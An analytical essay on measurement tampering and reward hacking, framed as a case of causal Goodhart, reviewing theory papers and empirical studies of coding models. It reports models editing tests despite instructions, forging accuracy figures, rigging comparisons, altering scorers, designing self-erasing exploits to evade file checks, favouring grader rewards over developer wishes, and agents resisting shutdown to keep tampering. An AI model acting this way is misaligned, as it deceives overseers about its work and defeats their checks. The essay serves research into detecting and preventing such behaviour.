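Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never be sure whether its reward represents something in the world or the process that delivers the reward. Their example, also used in an article for The Conversation, is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

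The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. On the box hypothesis, the reward follows the number on the box, and the camera's view is beside the point:

camera's view ← number on the box → reward

On the camera hypothesis, the reward follows whatever the camera sees:

number on the box → camera's view → reward

Both hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards, because the camera has always recorded the number on the box. To separate them, the agent must make the camera record a different number from the one on the box. It could write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the box hypothesis. This experiment is an intermediary intervention, like holding a photograph of a diamond in front of a vault's camera, even if the agent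 only wanted to learn how its reward works.

Designers could try to correct the agent by telling it that rewards from sheets of paper don't count, as a host suggests in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Cohen replies that the correction would have to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then amend the camera hypothesis so that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This version is more complicated but fits everything the agent has observed. This is why Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that people wanted the reward sent.

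Cohen explains in the interview that the full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of testing its hypotheses.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the box hypothesis is far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing them costs little.
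5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan would probably give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The last two concern how dangerous the agent would be. (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that could tamper in future has a reason to avoid being shut down now.) The first four explain why it would tamper at all, and some invented numbers show how they work together. Suppose that the agent earns 0.6 per step, that it could earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis were true, and that a test costs it 1 point. If it gives the camera hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, the expected gain from testing is

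0.1 × 0.4 × steps remaining

which exceeds the cost if more than 25 steps remain. An agent that plans only five steps ahead would expect to gain 0.2 and wouldn't run the test. Nor would one that gave the camera hypothesis a chance of one in a billion, unless it had more than 2.5 billion steps left.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions fail for some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" would be a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates its games, so the third assumption fails. Short-sighted agents violate the fourth, because a test uses up too much of the time they care about. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second.

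Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the more basic objection that an agent could earn plenty of reward in training without becoming a reward optimizer. Turner uses that term only for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, for example by taking the reward for eating pizza and leaving the pizza. He later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and, to do well, must treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. This is convincing for agents that have to discover their task from their reward, but a coding model also has written instructions.

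The experiment with the paper settles what causes the reward but not what the designer wants, and this is the important point for the reduction. The designer cared about the box all along, but the agent learns about G only through M, so it can't check G directly the way someone who doubts a thermometer can walk into the room. The causal graph labels one variable as the goal and another as the measure, but the agent never sees those labels, so it can be completely right about the causes of its reward and still pursue the wrong variable.

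### Two rounds of training

Training can also encourage tampering in an agent that has no hypotheses about its reward. To show this, we need a copy of each variable for every round:

agent₁ → G₁ → M₁ → agent₂ → G₂ → M₂

Each agent can also tamper, which adds an arrow from agent₁ to M₁ and another from agent₂ to M₂.

Suppose each agent attempts 100 tasks. The first agent tampers on 10 of them, skipping the work and overwriting the reading to "good". It works honestly on the other 90 and meets the goal on half of them. The sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, so 45 of the readings from honest attempts are good. The developers then train the next agent to imitate all 55 attempts that got a good reading. Ten of those readings are forged, so the next agent tampers on 18 per cent of its tasks. The table assumes that the success rate of honest work stays the same from one agent to the next.

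| Agent | Tasks it tampers on | Good readings | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Round 2 | 18 | 59 | 41 |
| After a further round of training | 31 | 65 | 35 |

Tampering always gets a good reading and honest work gets one only half the time, so the odds of tampering double each time. The readings make the agent appear to be improving.

Now suppose the first agent behaves the same way, but the developers use a second sensor to choose which attempts the second agent learns to imitate. This sensor is as accurate as the first, and the agent can't reach it. The sensor passes 45 of the honest attempts but only one of the 10 where the agent skipped the work. The second agent therefore tampers on about 2 per cent of its tasks and meets 49 goals instead of 41.

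The forged readings caused the eight lost goals. In the graph G → M, setting M can't affect G, but in the longer graph a path runs from M₁ through the second agent to G₂. Tampering with a training signal is therefore metric manipulation only within a single round. Over two rounds it changes more than the measure, though it is still causal Goodhart.

This process requires the first agent to have tampered, because otherwise there would have been no forged readings to imitate. Turner's objection does not rule it out, because the second agent may have picked up a habit without caring about reward.

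Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, directly tested the arrow from the measure to the next agent. They trained two small language models for 500 rounds on tasks such as summarising news articles. In two of the set-ups, the model did the task and then graded its own work. In one, that grade was the model's reward, while in the other the reward came from an outside measure of quality and the grade had no effect.

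When the models graded their own summaries, they overstated the quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the grade was their reward, and by about 0.55 if it wasn't. The prompts were identical, so Africa and Ting attribute the difference to the models' control over their reward. The 0.55 is ordinary overconfidence. Llama-3.1-8B earned a reward of about 0.95 for summaries that scored about 0.05 on the outside measure. When it was rewarded by the outside measure and didn't grade itself, its summaries scored about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so performance on the goal doesn't always collapse as the measure rises. Africa and Ting call the inflation wireheading. But they had let the models set their own reward, so by the designer's standard the inflation is closer to gaming a bad reward than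 to tampering.

Tampering can also persist without reinforcement, when an agent's successor inherits its code. Wang and colleagues used an AI auditor to check public records from five systems that rewrite their own software. It flagged at least one edit in 18 to 85 per cent of iterations, depending on the system. The flagged edits often survived in the line of versions leading to the best-scoring agent. Some flagged edits broke other rules, such as limits on access, and the auditor makes mistakes, so these percentages are not rates of measurement tampering. But an edit that raises a version's recorded score makes that version more likely to survive, and its successors inherit the edit.

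### Rewards that the agent cannot check

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They model this with a corruption function, C, which turns the true reward in each state of the world, s, into the reward that the agent observes:

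M(s) = C_s(G(s))

In the shower, C_s gives 1 whatever the true reward is. In most other states, it leaves the true reward unchanged.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. The robot can therefore learn how good the shower is only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-aggrandising", because no evidence from other states contradicts the high reward.

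They prove that no agent can deal with this in general. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for someone who knows how the rewards really work. In the world where an agent's regret is greatest, that regret is at least half of what the worst possible policy could suffer. The proof assumes a finite number of states, evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1, and, crucially, that any true reward function and any corruption function might be the real one.

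The proof pairs each world with another in which good and bad states swap places but the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot can shower, with an observed reward of 1 per hour, or bake cakes, with an observed reward of 0.6.

| | True reward for showering | True reward for baking |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 |

A robot that showers for k hours out of ten earns a true reward of 10 − k in world A and k in world B. The best policy in each world earns 10, so the robot's regret is k in world A and 10 − k in world B. One of these must be at least 5, which is half the worst policy's regret of 10. The robot cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

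Everitt and colleagues say this isn't surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore assume that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, two idealised agents do badly in some worlds. With ten states that might be corrupt, of which at most two are, each agent can end up losing 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1.

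One of these agents maximises observed reward, while the other uses it only as evidence of the true reward. For almost any set of initial beliefs, the second agent can still settle on a corrupt state, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. Like Ashton's dog, it is mistaken about how to get what it wants. An agent can therefore be misled by a corrupt reward without intending to tamper.

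The solution is to give the agent more information about the reward, for example from states other than the one it is in. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models this kind of information in a single verified record, and finds that they don't always act on what they can correctly state.

Everitt and colleagues support the reduction in one respect. They treat the shower, the hijacking of a reward channel and the boat race as examples of a single problem, and say that the source of the corruption doesn't matter in their basic model. The impossibility result assumes only that the measure may differ from the goal and that the agent has no other evidence about the goal.

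### What can the agent reach?

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, treat the source of the corruption as essential. They start with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI is "dualistic", meaning its actions affect the state of the world but not its own parts. They then add arrows from the agent's action to the parts that turn the state of the world into reward.

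| Arrow | What the agent changes | When this can raise its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward signal | Always |
| 2 | The reward function | When the agent has a reward function it can alter |
| 3 | The observation | When the reward depends on observations |
| 4 | The function that produces observations | When the reward depends on observations |
| 5 | The agent's belief about the world | When the reward depends on beliefs |
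| 6 | The rule for updating beliefs | When the reward depends on beliefs |

Arrows 1, 3 and 5 replace a value, while arrows 2, 4 and 6 change the process that produces a value. This matches the difference between overwriting and mechanism change. But in Majha and colleagues' examples, the changed process always produces the most rewarding result, so the effect is the same as overwriting every reading.

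The last two arrows come from an attempt to prevent tampering. A cleaning robot that loses reward when it sees dirt has a reason to close its eyes. If the reward depends instead on whether the robot believes there is dirt, closing its eyes no longer helps, because a sensible robot wouldn't conclude that the dirt had gone. But if the belief is stored as a number in the robot's memory, the robot could edit that number.

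Majha and colleagues define an agent as partially embedded if its actions can directly affect anything besides the state of the world. To find out whether it is vulnerable to wireheading, they compare it with a dualistic agent in the same environment, q. If Π_D(q) is the set of policies for the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) is the set for the partially embedded one, then

vulnerable: Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

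strongly vulnerable: Π_D(q) and Π_P(q) have no policy in common

Each condition must hold in every environment except "simple" ones, where one of the two sets contains every possible policy. A vulnerable agent may sometimes tamper, while a strongly vulnerable one always does. Majha and colleagues don't yet know how to reliably tell the two apart.

Majha and colleagues demonstrated the first four arrows in small grid games, using a program that approximates AIXI by searching through possible futures. The agent has to find a tile that dispenses reward, and it loses points for moving and for bumping into walls. Each game also has a blue tile that tampers with one part of the agent. In an existing version of the game, the blue tile sets every later reward to about 10 quadrillion, the largest whole number the software can handle safely. The researchers added versions in which the tile changes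 the reward function, fills the agent's view with gold, or changes the observation function so that every tile appears to contain gold.

The agent chose to tamper in all four versions. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. This is unsurprising, since the reward for tampering was 10 quadrillion. The games confirm that a planning agent will use these arrows when they lead to more reward, but they don't show how often agents would find such arrows outside a game designed to include them.

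### Is a larger graph enough?

Defenders of the reduction can reply that each of these complications only adds to the graph. The agent's uncertainty about its reward becomes a variable for its beliefs, training becomes a copy of the graph for each round, and access becomes a set of arrows into the evaluator. Majha and colleagues use causal diagrams themselves. This reply succeeds in defending the claim that tampering is a case of causal Goodhart, because the agent still raises M by a route that does not pass through G.

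It gives less support to the claim that tampering is only causal Goodhart. In the two-round example, the first agent's tampering is causal Goodhart whichever sensor the developers use for training. Yet tampering rises from 10 to 18 per cent with one sensor and falls to 2 per cent with the other. The definition of causal Goodhart covers only the goal, the measure and the route between them, so we can't predict from the classification alone whether tampering will rise or fall. That prediction depends on another arrow in the causal diagram.

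That arrow isn't unique to tampering, however. The boat that circled the lagoon learnt from its points too, so training reinforced its circling, and the points gave it no evidence that people wanted it to finish the race. Tampering also doesn't always involve such an arrow, since a model could falsify a log that nobody uses to score or train it.

Comparing agents with and without access to their evaluator distinguishes gaming from tampering, which the graph that Krakovna and Kumar used for tampering could not do. The boat would still circle the lagoon without access to the program that counts its points, but an agent that couldn't reach the tiles for its reward weights would have to stop flipping them.

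The comparison also includes some harmless behaviour. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may cover agents that correct a human mistake or improve their own observations. For example, a robot that wipes a smudge off its camera behaves differently from one that can't reach the camera. The idea of a Goodhart effect helps here, because wiping the lens strengthens the relationship between the image and the floor instead of breaking it.

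Tampering could therefore be a Goodhart effect that an agent produces by interfering with its evaluator. Whether an action counts as interference depends on where the evaluator begins, and Majha and colleagues call the boundary between the state of the world and the agent's observations a difficult modelling choice. For example, if a camera counts as part of the state of the world, a robot that turns it to the wall has only moved an object and, by their definition, hasn't tampered with anything.

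## How well does the description fit tampering by today's AI models?

Language models that write software often work in the same folder as the tests that score them, so they can usually access part of their evaluator. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on simple tasks that were easy to game, then gave them more complex ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that these models sometimes altered both their reward function and their training code to earn high rewards and avoid detection.

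Researchers have since recorded similar behaviour in released models. Most of these researchers count "cheating" or "reward hacking", which covers much more than measurement tampering, so their overall rates overstate how common tampering is.

### Edited tests and false comparisons

Zhong and colleagues gave eight models coding tasks with tests that a correct program would fail. They took standard tasks and either changed the expected answer in one test or added a test that contradicted another. In one task, a function should return 2 but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the written specification, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests. They counted any pass as cheating.

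OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of 349 tasks from real software projects when the tests included one wrong expected answer. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of 103 self-contained programming problems with the same kind of error. When the tests for the software projects contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent.

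The models cheated in several ways, only some of which involved tampering. On the software projects with contradictory tests, Claude models edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some programs kept track of earlier calls to return different outputs for the same input, and others detected the test and returned the output needed to pass.

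In one case of editing, researchers had planted an error in a test, which wrongly required a setting in a copied object to differ from the setting in the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement. This is a mechanism change, because the score still depends on the program through all the other tests. But the edit corrected the test, so the score tracked the goal better than before.

Claude had still broken the rule against editing tests. As with the agent that restores the intended weights by stepping on both weights' tiles, this is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition but, if the program works, not by Roger and colleagues'. The edit strengthened the relationship between measure and goal, so it is not a Goodhart effect. If it counts as tampering, it is a counterexample to the claim that all tampering is causal Goodhart. Other edits may have done damage, since an agent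 with two contradictory tests could delete the correct one.

GPT-5 passed contradictory tests without editing them. One project's tests required a single error code to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 wrote an error code that counts as equal to any text. In Python, a comparison can run code belonging to one of the objects being compared, so GPT-5's own code did part of the evaluation.

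For this one check, GPT-5 overwrote the reading, because the check passes whatever the error code is. But do(M = pass) would leave the program alone, and GPT-5's change made the program worse. Any other software that compares the error code with a piece of text will now get the wrong answer:

goal ← GPT-5's false comparison → test result

Metric manipulation requires that nothing else changes, so this case is causal Goodhart of a messier kind.

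### Invented results and altered scorers

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, the models could complete these honestly. A grader that the models could not access recomputed the answers, and logs recorded which files the models read or changed. The share of runs with an exploit was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8 per cent for o3, and 13.9 per cent, the highest, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

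Thaman defines tampering as modifying code or settings to change what is measured instead of improving the solution. Tampering made up 19 per cent of the exploits. The 13 models' exploit rates averaged about 5 per cent, so tampering occurred in roughly one run in a hundred. This estimate may be slightly high, because a run with several kinds of exploit counts as tampering if any of them was.

In a typical case, the agent reasoned that changing the number of repetitions in a speed test would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster, and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". This is another mechanism change, because the reported figure still depends partly on how fast the code is. It did not improve the agent's final score, because Thaman's grader measured speed separately.

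DeepSeek-R1-Zero went further on a task to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checks submissions and found that it looked for accuracy figures and a model file but never loaded the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then invented figures that were plausible for the data and submitted them with an empty file. The submission passed the automated checks and failed only when the hidden grader recomputed the results.

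Thaman classifies this as "sequence manipulation", which means skipping required steps. Causally, it is closer to overwriting than the speed test is, because no trained model influenced the accuracy figures. It is also a real example of forging readings to look like genuine ones.

Yet do(M = m) leaves out something important. Suppose that DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have trained a good model half the time if it had tried. An intervention on the figures alone would leave the chance of a good model at 50 per cent. In fact the chance was zero, because the agent invented the figures instead of doing the training:

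trained model ← decision to invent the figures → reported accuracy

An agent that forges a reading often avoids the work that the reading was meant to measure. When it does, its decision to forge raises the measure and reduces progress toward the goal, so a forged reading is evidence of failure.

The closest match to do(M = m) comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the findings in the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's behaviour and safety), describes two cases in which the model altered the scoring system to return perfect scores every time, regardless of the work it had done.

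An agent can get the same result at several stages of a test run. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists three tricks, which affect different links in this chain:

program's output → comparison with the expected answer → test result → report

One trick ends the run before any comparison takes place. Another makes every comparison succeed, as GPT-5's error code did for text. The third changes failures to passes when the results are reported. If M is the final report, all three overwrite it, but they differ in what information survives. The comparisons still take place under the third trick, so somebody who obtained the original results could recover the true score, whereas the first trick prevents any results from being produced.

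Tampering can also make no difference to the score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents difficult programming problems in a folder where the agents could edit the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro modified the test script before its last run on one of 145 problems, but its program also passed the original script. In 3.4 per cent of runs it deleted the test script after solving the problem. The researchers think it had learnt to clean up its own test files, and they don't count the deletions as reward hacking.

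### Programs written for the test

A special-cased program contains answers for the inputs that the tests use and doesn't solve the general problem. For example, a program that should recognise prime numbers might simply list the right answers for the ten numbers in the test. The test is intact and correctly reports that the program got all ten right:

general solution → tests passed ← listed answers

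Special-casing has the same graph as the boat that circled the lagoon, so it is also causal Goodhart. But it isn't measurement tampering, because the agent changed only the program it was supposed to write.

Researchers generally distinguish tampering with tests from overfitting to them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, separates "test-oracle tampering" from "visible-test overfitting". The first means changing whatever decides if the code is correct, including tests and expected outputs, and the second means fitting the code to the tests the agent can see. Thaman makes a similar distinction.

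The scores alone can't show whether an agent listed the answers or replaced the score, because either agent passes every visible test, with or without a general solution. New inputs can reveal the difference. The original scorer will fail a special-cased program on inputs the program doesn't list, while a scorer that always returns 1.0 will pass any program on any input.

Gabor and colleagues therefore held back 30 per cent of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Gemini never. Claude Code's hard-coding sometimes failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who looked only at successful runs would have missed some attempts. Claude Code also wrote what the researchers call heuristic solutions for 20.7 per cent of the problems. One kind handles small inputs correctly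 and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Such a program may be a sincere attempt to solve the problem, and either way it doesn't interfere with the measurement.

GPT-5's error code is harder to classify. Like special-casing, it is part of the submitted program and leaves the test file unchanged. But a special-cased program gives the expected answer, which the test compares correctly, whereas GPT-5 corrupted the comparison. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the comparison belongs to the evaluator, even though the agent supplied the code that carries it out. It probably does, because the designer relied on that comparison to tell right answers from wrong ones.

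Reading the answers also leaves the evaluator intact. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In two tasks, the model gained information without changing the scoring. In one, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in the other, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

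Their effect on the measurement was still very large. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

Whether cheating counts as tampering doesn't depend on how serious it is, either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. Breaking into a company's systems to find answers is far worse than editing one line of a test, but only the edit is tampering according to the causal graph.

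At the other extreme, *The Verification Horizon* describes a model that noted an instruction not to modify the tests, then created and ran its own separate test file. Adding a file to a folder of tests may break a rule without changing the existing measurements.

### Do models tamper because they are failing?

The altered tasks in ImpossibleBench are a poor test of whether agents tamper selectively, because even a correct program fails the tests. An agent that cheats there may have met the goal of writing a correct program and be responding only to the measure, the failed tests. For the same reason, GPT-5's cheating rate of 76 per cent is weak evidence of how often it would cheat on a task with sound tests.

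Nine of the problems in Gabor and colleagues' study had unreliable tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. These rates are many times higher than those on the 145 problems with sound tests, although nine is a small sample.

Feedback also increases cheating, but has a smaller effect. On the software projects with contradictory tests, letting models submit several times, with reports of failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after failing to pass legitimately.

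Difficulty matters too, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. Thaman made the honest work harder, with more data and tighter limits, without changing the opportunities for exploits. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, though the latter increase is too small to be reliable on its own. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They point out that an agent may have to understand a complicated project even to find a shortcut. The two results are compatible if harder work makes cheating more attractive but a complicated project makes it more difficult.

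Thaman found that in longer sequences of tasks, exploits became much more common once the sequence reached a fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check. A perfectly selective agent would have to know whether it had succeeded, but these agents seem to have used more exploits when they couldn't tell. If so, their exploits depended on how likely they thought they were to fail, which is only loosely related to whether they would have failed.

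All of this evidence concerns cheating in general. It makes selective tampering plausible, but most of the published rates don't separate altering tests from writing programs that special-case them or stealing answers.

### Did the models know that the designer would object?

Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited a test after reading an instruction not to. In a comment beside the edit, it explained why the original requirement made no sense in Python. The comment presents the edit as a correction and doesn't mention the instruction. The comment is good evidence that the model changed the test on purpose, but it doesn't show that the model regarded the edit as cheating.

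Changing the instructions helps separate disobedience from misunderstanding. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, giving the models no tools except the ability to submit code. All four prompts forbade modifying the tests. The strictest also told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code to pass. GPT-5 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time with either of the two loosest prompts, and 1 per cent of the time with the strictest.

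Much of GPT-5's cheating on those problems may therefore have come from a wrong guess about what the researchers wanted. But a clear objection often didn't prevent cheating. o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time with the strictest prompt. On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time with a similarly strict prompt and 66 per cent with a looser one.

Thaman's models had less warning, because their instructions didn't mention evaluation, monitoring or cheating. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit rationale, in which the model usually presented the exploit as an ordinary way to save effort. DeepSeek-R1-Zero described inventing accuracy figures as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The model chose the figures to satisfy the checker, which is evidence of purpose but only weak evidence that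 it expected anyone to object. The other 28 per cent had no stated rationale, and Thaman warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

Concealment is stronger evidence. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model once chose a less suspicious submission over a nearly perfect one that had obviously been produced by cheating, and reasoned explicitly about avoiding detection. In two other cases, it used unfair methods, such as administrator access to the correct answers, after deliberating about the ethics. These cases do not directly concern the two altered scorers, but together they show that the model could recognise cheating as something people would object to.

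METR found comparable behaviour in a study of AI models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study included the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter that campaigns on AI safety, reports that one agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, so that checks for altered files would miss it. An agent that had merely misunderstood the task would have no reason to hide the alteration. The newsletter also reports METR's finding that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

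The most direct test of whether a model puts its score above the designer's wishes involved no tampering. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI deception, trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and it did so more as training went on. Like the dog whose owner scores it by the barometer, o3 pursued the score even after learning that people wanted something else.

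Developers now look for this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model may also be aware of grading without writing about it. An agency's account of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Digital Applied, 2026) reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of grader hacking was high, and describes 6 per cent as actively exploitative. Awareness of a grader is much more common than exploitation, so awareness alone is poor evidence of tampering.

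### Does training spread the behaviour?

The altered tests, invented figures and rewritten scorers all come from evaluations, so none of them shows what happens when developers reward a model for tampering. Thaman offers indirect evidence by comparing two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same initial training. After that, DeepSeek-V3 learnt mainly from examples of good answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the gap was large on all four kinds of task.

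The models also used different types of exploit. DeepSeek-V3 mostly found leaked information, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered. This fits the theory that reward strengthens whatever earns a high score. But the models' entire later training differed, as Thaman acknowledges, and the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero ever received a reward for tampering. It might instead have learnt a general habit of doing whatever produces an acceptable result.

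Rogero cites a technical report on the Qwen Team's coding model as some evidence that successful reward hacking during training strengthens the habit. The agents in that report used GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and tried other commands when the researchers blocked some of their actions. This supports the general mechanism in the case of fetching answers. Africa and Ting's experiment tests more directly how control over a measure affects a model in training. In it, two small models inflated their own grades more when the grades were their reward.

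### How many cases does do(M = m) describe?

The table covers five cases in which a model altered or invented a measurement, followed by two that left the evaluator intact.

| Case | What the agent changed | Kind of change | Evidence that it knew of an objection | Does do(M = m) describe it fully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 reverses a faulty test | One test's requirement | Mechanism change | Strong: instructions forbade it | No, the other tests still depend on the program |
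| GPT-5 makes an error code equal any text | A comparison inside its own program | Overwriting of one check | Fairly strong: instructions said to stop at flawed tests | No, the program also got worse |
| An agent changes the repetitions in a speed test | A setting of the speed test | Mechanism change | Weak: it cited convenience | No, the code's speed still matters |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero invents accuracy figures | The reported figures | Overwriting | Weak: it cited lack of time | No, inventing the figures replaced the work |
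| Claude Mythos Preview alters its scorer | The scorer's output | Overwriting | Indirect: it hid cheating in another case | Yes |
| Coding agents list the tested answers | Their own programs | Not tampering | Varies | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol reveals hidden tests | Nothing in the evaluator | Not tampering | METR's rules treat it as cheating | No |

A plain do(M = m) fully describes only one of the five altered measurements. It would not fully describe that one either if Claude Mythos Preview changed the scorer only because the model was failing the task, since the goal would then have influenced the decision to tamper.

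Causal Goodhart fits much better. It covers four of the five cases, all except Claude Sonnet 3.7's edit, which corrected the test. But it also covers the special-cased programs and the stolen answers, so a researcher can't use it to tell which of these agents interfered with a measurement.

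## Does the classification change which remedies work?

If measurement tampering is a case of causal Goodhart, the remedies for causal Goodhart should work on it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests two. One is to check that the measure causes the goal before trying to raise the measure. The other is to choose between options by their readings without changing the options. For example, somebody who needs a tall person to change a light bulb could look for one on a basketball court, because choosing a player doesn't alter the player's height or skill.

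Checking whether a measure causes the outcome it tracks does little to prevent tampering. A good sensor doesn't cause what it measures, so every good sensor fails this check, whether or not an agent can tamper with it. A failed check only gives the designer a reason not to force the reading up, which the designer had no plan to do. An agent rewarded for the reading could learn that raising it doesn't improve the outcome and still keep tampering.

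### Choosing among 1,000 policies

Selection looks more promising because, by Garrabrant's test, it should eliminate causal Goodhart. The essay's example is choosing an algorithm by its performance on some test inputs. Causal Goodhart cannot occur there because the choice doesn't affect how the algorithm performs.

Suppose a designer chooses in this way among 1,000 policies, or rules for how an agent should act. The goal and the measure have the same normal distributions as in the earlier worked example. Ten of the policies tamper with the measure so that their reading is 5, and their average value of G is 0. Among the other 990, the policy with the highest reading will typically have a reading of about 3.6 and a G of about 2.9. But the designer picks the highest reading overall, which almost certainly belongs to a tampering policy, and so gets a G of 0 on average.

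The measure failed even though the designer only selected among policies, so by Garrabrant's test the failure doesn't seem to be causal Goodhart. From the designer's position, it looks more like extremal Goodhart, because the highest readings come from unusual policies.

Defenders of the reduction can reply that we should apply the test to the agent's actions. Although the designer selects among the ten policies, each policy intervenes on its own reading. If we looked only at cases where a policy got a high reading without forging it, G would usually be high too. So the failure disappears when the agent stops intervening, as the test requires.

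This reply defends the classification, but it doesn't make the remedy work. Even if the designer selects instead of intervening, the policies can still intervene, so selection is safe from tampering only if the designer has already protected the measure. Garrabrant's example works because an algorithm that only returns answers can't change how somebody marks them.

Quantilization, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends for extremal Goodhart, works better here. It means choosing at random from the options with high readings instead of taking the highest. The top 100 of the 1,000 policies would include the 10 tamperers and 90 honest policies, so the designer would avoid a tamperer nine times in ten. The average value of G would be about 1.4, half that of the best honest policy but much better than 0. Quantilization would fail if 100 or more policies tampered, because the top 100 would then contain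 only tamperers.

### Heart drugs and an honest measure

Better causal knowledge fixes some cases of causal Goodhart. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs saved lives.

Patients first tried the drugs while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 75 per cent of patients, and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were dangerous. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in the final analysis, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with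 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

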